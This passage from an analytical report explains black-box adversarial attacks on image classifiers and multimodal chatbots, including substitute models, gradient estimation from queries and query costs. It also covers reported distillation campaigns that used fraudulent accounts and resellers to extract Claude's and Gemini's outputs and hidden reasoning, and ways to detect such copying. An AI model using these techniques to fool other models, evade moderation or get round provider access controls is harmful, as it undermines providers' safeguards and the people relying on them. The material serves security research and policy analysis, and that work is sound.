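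These were real services, but the targets were simple models in the team's own accounts, so the experiments don't show how a more complicated commercial product would have performed. The targets also misread 5% to 8% of digits before any attack, and the reported rates may include some of those errors.

Finding errors took far fewer queries than recovering parameters. Papernot and colleagues note that Tramèr, Zhang and others needed 108,200 label queries in 2016 to recover a network with 2,225 parameters. Papernot and colleagues needed 2,000 for substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters, because the substitutes didn't have to match the target exactly.

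The attacker doesn't need to know the target's model type. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples transfer between models trained by different techniques, and that a neural network or a logistic regression can serve as the substitute for targets such as decision trees.

### Attacks without a substitute

An attacker can also search for errors by querying the target directly. If it returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient. In the stop-sign classifier, raising x₁ by 0.01 gives a score of 0.43 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.37. The difference divided by the distance is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, which is the weight on x₁. Doing this for every pixel of a photograph would take too many queries, so Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once in random patterns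 and averaged the results:

∇F(x) ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ_i δ_i F(x + σδ_i),

where F is the score, the δ_i are n random patterns and σ sets how strongly each is applied.

When the target returned only a label, the attackers had to construct their own score. They added random noise to an image many times and counted how often the label they wanted still appeared. This works, but it takes many queries to get one number that an API that returns scores would provide immediately.

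Later attacks need fewer queries. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that make the correct label less likely, without estimating a gradient. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a method for targets that return only labels. The attacker starts with an image that the target already gets wrong and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. They then use more queries to estimate which way the boundary between the two labels faces, and take a step based on that estimate. As they repeat this process, the image looks more like the original.

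The table gives the number of queries each attack needed to alter one photograph. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

| Attack | What the target returns | Goal | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Square Attack* | Scores | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 on average, depending on the model |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Scores for all labels | A chosen wrong label | 11,550 (median) |
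| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | A chosen wrong label | 49,624 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | A chosen wrong label | 2.7 million (median) |
| *HopSkipJumpAttack* | Top label only | Any wrong label | About 1,000 |
| *HopSkipJumpAttack* | Top label only | A chosen wrong label | 10,000 to 20,000 |

The fall from 2.7 million to 20,000 queries overstates the improvement, because the later result involved larger changes to pixels. The 2018 attack had to keep every pixel within 0.05 of its original value. In the 2019 targeted tests on photographs, the largest change to a pixel was still typically 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

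Hiding scores makes an attack much more expensive. In 2018 Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its classifiers. At that price, the 2018 targeted attack would cost about $28 per image with full scores and about $6,500 with labels only.

A substitute requires the same number of queries however many inputs the attacker alters. Papernot and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial digits after 800 queries. A direct attack on 10,000 images would take 310,000 queries, even at 31 per image. But digits are easier to attack than photographs with a thousand possible labels, and Papernot and colleagues allowed much larger changes to each pixel. Ilyas and colleagues point out that substitutes are less reliable for targeted attacks, because an altered image may fool the target without producing the label the attacker wants.

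Researchers have also attacked commercial products directly. Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a few labels with scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports fooling Clarifai's brand and celebrity classifiers using only the names they returned, though these classifiers were generally harder to attack than the usual research models.

### Why errors transfer, and when they don't

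Models trained for the same task tend to divide the possible inputs in similar ways. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured this for digit classifiers. For one pair of neural networks, an average image had to move a distance of 1.64 in an adversarial direction to cross the first network's boundary, where the label changes. The second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. An attacker who pushes an image a little further than the substitute requires will therefore usually fool the target too. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) also found that the boundaries of different photograph classifiers line up well, and gives this as a partial explanation for untargeted transfer.

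*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for these similar boundaries. It argues that models learn patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. A classifier might recognise dogs partly by their ears and partly by faint pixel patterns that people don't notice. Two models trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so disturbing those patterns will fool both.

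They tested the idea by altering photographs slightly so that an ordinary classifier mislabelled them, a cat as a dog, for example. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs, using those wrong labels. The training data looked mislabelled to a person, but the new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could only have learned this from the slight alterations, so the ones that turned "cat" into "dog" must have contained useful information about dogs.

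This is good evidence that such patterns exist and that models use them, but it doesn't show that they cause all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't rely on them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile patterns depend on the same regularities as the sturdier ones, so they may be less strange than they seem.

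An attack transfers better when the substitute's and target's gradients point in similar directions. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measures this similarity with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the stop-sign example, the cosine is 0.999 for the pair where the attack transferred and 0.38 for the pair where it didn't. The target's complexity also matters, because simpler models err only after larger changes to the input.

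Two vulnerable models don't always share their errors. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits to create a task on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. In their ordinary tests, about 25 of 44 independent directions of attack transferred on average between two simple networks, but only about 2 of 15 transferred between two convolutional networks, which are designed for images.

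Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, can also reduce transfer. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way. When the training and the attack both changed pixels by up to 0.3, only 1.31% of the substitute's adversarial examples fooled the classifier. That share rose to 10.30% when the attack changed pixels by up to 0.4, and to 38.54% when the attack used 0.3 but the training had used only 0.15.

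### Published models as ready-made substitutes

An attacker can download a suitable model to use as the substitute, without training one or querying the target to build it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes attacks made with CLIP models, which match pictures to descriptions and are free to download. In one case, the attackers altered an AI-generated picture of a woman so that the CLIP models processed it like a picture of a man. They then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original and altered pictures side by side, and it answered that they showed two different people. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking made the same mistake.

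*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives similar examples from the ordinary web versions of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's chatbots, including a panda that all three described as a dog. Such examples show that transfer to current products is possible, but not how often it happens.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack tested with 1,000 image pairs on each of five closed models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Newer models aren't necessarily harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded 69.20% of the time on Claude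 4.6 and 76.50% on the newer Claude 4.7.

Older methods often fail completely. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested four of them on six closed models and counted a success only when the similarity score for the model's answer reached 0.9 out of 1. All four had a 0.0% success rate on every model. Even a threshold of 0.5 would have raised the success rate to at most 12%, because the average similarity never exceeded 0.06.

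*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers transferred attacks that cause image moderation to fail, as well as ones that make a chatbot misdescribe a picture. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes images made with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, to make a chatbot's answers needlessly long and so waste the provider's computing power. GPT-4o wrote 22.7% more words in response to these images than to those from an earlier attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 30.6% more. The test used only 50 images, and the comparison doesn't show how much longer the answers were than normal.

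*One Attack to Fool Them All* warns that its success rates don't show that every other model is equally vulnerable. Providers can also change a hosted model without notice, so another team may not be able to reproduce a result.

These experiments show that public models make good substitutes, but none measures how much a particular open release increases a closed model's vulnerability. CLIP models already work against several companies' products, so another general image model may add little. A company that sells a fine-tuned version of a downloadable model probably faces a greater risk, because the attacker can start with nearly the same parameters. In one of Papernot and colleagues' tests, a substitute with the target's architecture produced adversarial examples that transferred 75.74% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other designs. That test matched only the architecture,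 so sharing most of the parameters could increase transfer further.

Weaknesses in safeguards can also carry over from one model to another, as *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports for image generators.

Defenders can use transfer too. *PAST2HARM* points out that testers can look for faults in an accessible model and then check whether a closed one shares them, which makes closed systems much cheaper to evaluate. Outside researchers benefit most, since a provider can already study its own model's parameters. But the provider still has to fix the faults that others find, and it can't withdraw the public model that attackers use to look for more.

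## Company and government reports of large-scale extraction, 2024 to 2026

Reports of extraction outside the laboratory come from the providers and from US government agencies. The underlying account records are private, so outsiders have to judge the reports by their detail, their consistency and the interests of the people who wrote them.

### The first accusations

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after the release of R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported at the time that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI was looking into.

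In a letter to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI claimed that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written software to automatically collect answers for distillation. These claims don't show how many answers DeepSeek collected.

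Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on the same day. It describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The prompts told Gemini to reason in the user's language and covered a wide range of tasks, so Google concluded that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the full reasoning traces. If so, whoever ran the campaign may have gained little from it.

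Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world without naming any. It also said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges in its introduction that Google identified no particular actors. It later wrongly lists Google's report, alongside those from Anthropic and OpenAI, as attributing campaigns to "particular Chinese entities with high confidence".

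### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic gave the first large numbers on 23 February 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek.

Anthropic says the campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, which are writing code, using software tools and working through tasks with many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and write versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot collected material on data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,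 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators accusing Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. If the figures are right, Alibaba collected more in 45 days than the other three companies had in all the campaigns Anthropic described in February. The targets were similar, and Retail Gazette (2026) lists them as Claude's handling of longer and more complex tasks and its approach to reasoning and decisions.

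Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of Claude, accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation and gives counts for five. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the number of days in each period, taking "May to July" as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
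| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Did the same with selected customers, and extracted hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Captured Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it for training |
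| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The counts add up to about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of that. The 28.8 million in the June letter can't be added, because the period it covers overlaps with that of the 151 million count from May until 5 June. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges over three months and DeepSeek's over two weeks, so DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day.

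Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sold Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over one ten-day period and presented the replies to customers as the work of its own Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly picked out customers who reached its models through outside coding tools and sent some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic found confidential material in this traffic, including working passwords for a Russian government database. It believes the customers did not know their data was going to an American company.

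Anthropic alleges that the training data of SenseTime, a company better known for image recognition, included users' conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from applications and routing services that logged the conversations they handled. A company that buys such transcripts can train on Claude's answers without querying Claude, so a count of its queries would miss this training. Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime, or for MiniMax in this second report.

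### What the US government added

In a memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House also accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. Kratsios conceded that the copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. They build similar models to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

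On 8 September, the NSA (electronic intelligence), the FBI and CISA (civilian cybersecurity) published an advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accuse six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report. The sixth is StepFun. The agencies say the companies have taken "billions of tokens" over "millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, from Grok and Gemini as well as Claude and GPT.

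The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than the companies in two ways. They call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy, a claim that needs separate evidence. They also write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this wording is cautious. Beijing may have known about the campaigns without ordering them.

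Much of the advisory lists which companies copied which American models, and for what purposes. These cover legal work, writing, software engineering, mathematics, customer service and image creation, a much wider range than Anthropic describes. The entry on DeepSeek can't be right as written. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September.

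Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain some of this. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, and V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, came too late for the original R1 but could have contributed to the May update, and GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.2. But the entry doesn't specify which versions it means, and none of them would explain why the stated period ended before GPT-5 was available. Perhaps the drafters merged several campaigns under one set of dates.

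Because the entry's date is muddled, the list doesn't show that DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 by copying these models, though it doesn't rule out copying either. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the list clearly existed in time.

Other entries also look careless. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is an odd example of a restricted capability because OpenAI released its weights. It also includes one Google image model twice, the second time under its nickname, Nano Banana.

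The accounts conflict more seriously over Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that impressed the American industry in July 2026. The agencies write that Moonshot trained it on "significant Claude Fable 5 data". CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that a senior White House official also accused Moonshot in July of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3. According to Anthropic's September report, however, Moonshot's relayed traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The only company the report describes going after Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot got Fable's answers second-hand, or if the agencies have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. Still, it's strange that Anthropic didn't mention Moonshot copying Fable, since it had good reason to publicise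 the copying of its best public model.

### Connecting an account to a company

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese buyers go through resellers. These resellers open large numbers of accounts, often under false identities, and pass along their customers' requests. The advisory describes the same trade, as well as teams sharing premium subscriptions, and requests sent through cloud companies or routing services that remove information about the sender. According to Anthropic's February post, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

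This mixing makes requests hard to attribute. When a request reaches Claude through a reseller's account, Anthropic can't tell from the account alone whether the customer was an AI company, a student or a fraudster. Anthropic's September report gives examples from other kinds of misuse. A studio in China that ran a network of deceptive dating apps got access through resellers, and one reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

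Anthropic needs evidence from the requests themselves. In February it said it had matched internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans.

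A trail to named employees is strong evidence if Anthropic has described its logs accurately. Timing is weaker evidence, because many people start using a new model on the day it comes out. Some of the September inferences are weaker still. Anthropic believes that MiniMax secretly owns a reseller and set it up to harvest conversations, partly because the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But any business that sells restricted American models to Chinese customers might do the same, since those customers can easily get Chinese models elsewhere. Anthropic says only that Xiaomi "may have" extended a free trial of its MiMo model to collect conversations for distillation, and it bases this largely on when the traffic began.

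An AI company's employees might use Claude only for help with their code, so their use of it doesn't prove that the company trained on the answers. To show that, Anthropic relies on the content of the prompts. In February it gave an example of a harmless-looking instruction to act as an expert data analyst, and said that variations on such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Alibaba's requests allegedly all included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering. It's hard to think of an ordinary reason to want that millions of times. In September, Anthropic also claimed to know that Alibaba had turned the transcripts into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it didn't explain how it knew what Alibaba had done with them.

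The advisory gives less evidence. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies got this information. Intelligence agencies normally withhold such details to protect their sources, so readers can check the entries only against public facts such as release dates.

### Interests and independence

The accusers all have something to gain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the accusation against Alibaba to Anthropic's planned public sale of shares, since investors will want to know whether rivals can copy its main asset. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini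 over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero". CNAS argues for government action and says policymakers "cannot wait for complete information".

The accusations may be true even though the accusers have an interest in making them. A company about to sell shares would also take a risk by making detailed false claims about Alibaba in a letter to senators. False claims are probably less of a concern than selective reporting, since the accusers chose what to count, which periods to report and what to leave out.

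The three companies and three agencies also shouldn't be counted as six independent sources, because Anthropic says it shares technical evidence with other AI companies and with the authorities. The advisory seems to contain some of that evidence. In February, Anthropic described prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. The Next Web's summary of the advisory describes the same technique in nearly the same words. A reader can't tell whether the agencies observed it themselves or are repeating what Anthropic told them.

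OpenAI's letter of 12 February is more useful as a second source on DeepSeek, because OpenAI based its claims on its own account records and made them before Anthropic had published anything. The letter describes similar behaviour, with DeepSeek employees using software to collect answers through intermediaries. Both accusations could still be exaggerated, but it seems unlikely that two rival companies would independently invent the same story about DeepSeek.

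### Replies from China

The accused companies have mostly left public denials to their government, and their failure to respond to the press is neither a denial nor an admission. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter, nor did Alibaba when Reuters asked about Anthropic's. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to The Next Web's report on it.

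Chinese officials rejected the advisory within two days. The foreign ministry called it "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called it a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, and the state-run newspaper Global Times quotes it at length in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world. It objected that the United States had used its security agencies to protect particular companies' interests. It also complained that some US companies abuse their market position by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their terms, and suggested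 that the accusations were meant to justify those terms.

The ministry's main counter-claim is that American companies distil Chinese models. On 27 July it said it understood that "many" US companies had done this, and in September it added that the companies' own research reports disclose it. Xinhua's account of the September statement, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), doesn't name any of them.

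The counter-claim is probably true to some extent, as the OpenThoughts project got its best results with one of Alibaba's models as the teacher. However, nobody in the dispute seems to be objecting to distillation itself, which Anthropic, Google and the agencies all accept as a legitimate technique. They object to companies using false accounts to get answers that the provider had refused to sell them, and distilling an open-weight model doesn't require a false account.

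The complaint about geographic restrictions is more relevant because it challenges the rule that makes the access unauthorised. If it is unfair for a provider to refuse customers because of where they live, getting round the refusal looks less serious. But this is an argument against the rule, and it doesn't depend on whether the companies broke it.

### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026, Reuters published evidence that doesn't depend on American account records, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), says the documents show distillation from American models spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers used the models to answer questions, write code and solve hard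 problems. Companies then developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training.

Three papers describe different ways of using output from OpenAI's models to train other models. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and using the plans to help train a smaller model.

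People wrote these documents for their own purposes, mostly before the dispute became public, and had little reason to invent a dependence on American models. The Alibaba paper is particularly useful because the company itself describes training Qwen models on an American rival's answers, which is evidence against any suggestion that the whole subject is an American fabrication.

But the documents don't confirm the campaigns Anthropic describes. They concern OpenAI's models more than Claude, and the dataset with a published size is tiny by comparison. None of the three examples involves fake accounts or hidden reasoning, though people running a covert campaign would be unlikely to describe it in an academic paper. Reuters also notes that distillation isn't illegal and that people do it in many other countries.

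The government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. A policy package that eight agencies published in January 2026 covers distillation along with other kinds of training, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted ways of reducing the computing power AI needs. This fits the agencies' careful use of the word "awareness" fairly well.

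Reuters' interviews suggest that Chinese officials were more flexible in private than in public. A US official said that at a July meeting in Chengdu, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft. They promised nothing specific, according to the official. Another person said Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

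### What an exchange count leaves out

Counts of exchanges, such as 16 million and 151 million, have shaped the public argument, but they don't show how much text was involved, and outsiders can't check how long the exchanges were. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, or perhaps three pages of text, the total would be 26 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whose estimate CNAS quotes, put all 16 million exchanges from February at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. At that rate, MiniMax's share would be about 120 to 325 billion tokens, roughly five to twelve times as much.

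CNAS compares Lambert's figure with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that the extracted text would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", even when divided among the three companies. But a third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The companies also had unequal shares of the exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

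Much of the traffic may never have become training data. In a coding session, a model may send dozens of requests to fix one fault. Each would presumably count as an exchange, although the copier gets only one worked example from all of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to tidy up text it had already captured, according to Anthropic. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to serve paying customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges.

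A small number of exchanges can matter just as much as a large one. The Shanghai group started from about 5,000 of o1's answers, and the s1 group used 1,000 of Gemini's, picked from 59,000. Anthropic's smallest figure in February, the 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek, is about two and a half times the number s1 selected from.

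## Estimates of how much copying contributed to rival models

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, as Khaleej Times reported in November 2026. Checking this claim would require knowing how good the Chinese models would have been if their developers had spent the same time and money on other methods instead of using copied answers. No published study has measured this for any of the accused companies.

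The number of exchanges in a campaign measures how much data a company collected, but not how much its model learned from that data. Nathan Lambert, whose token estimate CNAS used, made this point himself in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026). He thought 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model, since his own group's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training. But he called quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher model unexpectedly make the student model worse.

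A narrow gap in test scores doesn't show how much copying contributed either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 tests. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the US agencies, Chinese companies were already running distillation campaigns while the gap was growing. The campaigns may still have helped, because American models were improving too. SCSP accepts that some of the Chinese gains came from genuine engineering, and that test scores can't separate those from the gains due to copying.

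### Models that give another company's name

Some models name the wrong company when people ask who made them. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested eight models for this, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test starts with 50 prompts about details such as the model's team and location. Software repeatedly rewrites the prompts to find versions that make the model contradict its true identity, and another model judges the replies. *STEMMA* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the models that claimed another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

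Lambert thinks copying explains why Chinese models output text identifying them as Claude. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he argues that a model trained to predict the next word learns clusters of words that recur in its training data, and that Claude's reasoning traces would contain such clusters.

But Claude's words are also all over the public web. Gudibande and colleagues and the hobbyist who fine-tuned Qwen both got most of their training data from answers that other people had posted. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says reasoning traces are now so common online that even a developer trying to exclude them would probably miss some. A company that never queried Claude could therefore scrape the web and end up with a model that sometimes says it is Claude. The *STEMMA* result fits both querying and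 scraping, because the companies whose models are most attractive to copy also have the most quoted chatbots.

The habit can also pass through a third model. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 had learned habits from Claude, Inkling could have inherited them without Thinking Machines copying Claude.

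False positives are therefore likely. A clean result means little too, since a copier can delete every mention of "Claude" with a simple search.

### Similar wording and improbable text

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of identifying a student model's teacher. They trained each small student model on answers from one of three teachers and kept the 19 students that improved. They then used each method to pick the teacher from four candidates. The table shows how often each method was right.

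| What the test compares | Teacher was Llama 3.3 70B | Teacher was Qwen3-8B | Teacher was GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shared word sequences | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Similarity of meaning | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| How probable the student finds each teacher's text | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, relative to an earlier version of the student | 100% | 100% | 100% |

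Testing for shared wording correctly identified the copied model every time for the Llama students, but identified the wrong model every time for the GPT-OSS students.

Measuring how probable the student finds a text did even worse, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the same measurement for an earlier model from the same line. Their score for a candidate teacher's answer y to a question x is

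score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y),

where ℓ is a model's average loss per token (lower means it finds the text more probable), S is the student and R is the earlier version. Suppose candidate A writes plain prose, on which the earlier version's loss is 1.1 and the student's is 1.0. Candidate B writes more unusual prose, and the loss falls from 1.9 to 1.4. The student still finds A's text more probable, but something between the two versions made it much better at predicting B's. The scores are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the test picks B.

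In these experiments, one of the four candidates was always the teacher. A real model's teacher may not be among the candidates, or the model may not have one. To limit false attributions, Rawat and colleagues name a teacher only if its lead over the runner-up clearly exceeds a threshold set on known cases and two separate sets of questions point to the same teacher. When they scored candidates for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek's R1.

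The method needs an earlier version that hadn't itself learned from the suspects, which may be hard to find for a company that has been distilling for years. It also assumes one teacher, used in the last stage of training, while Anthropic and the US agencies describe companies drawing on several. (One of the authors works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such a test.)

Shared mistakes seem to be better evidence of copying than shared wording, because there are many ways to be wrong, though separately trained models also make some of the same mistakes, which is why adversarial examples transfer between them. Similar patterns of weakness are looser evidence. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular tests but lagged well behind in cybersecurity and mathematics, and suggests that this could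 be a sign of distillation. It could equally mean that Moonshot put its effort into the popular tests.

Even a perfect test of provenance would identify the teacher model but wouldn't show how much skill the student gained from it. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, two student models had the same accuracy although one's responses were far more like the teacher's, so resemblance is a poor guide to how much a student learned.

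### Kimi K3 and hidden reasoning

The most discussed forensic evidence so far comes from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers had recovered what appears to be the hidden reasoning of several closed models, through a flaw that the providers have since fixed. They took the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a question, often only five to nine tokens, and placed it at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning. Kimi K3 then wrote the rest of its reasoning and its whole answer on its own.

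Kimi K3's answers moved towards Opus's even when the borrowed opening words were as bland as "Louis Bachelier was". On one finance problem, both models began with the heading "Setting Up the Problem", which Kimi K3 hadn't used without the borrowed words.

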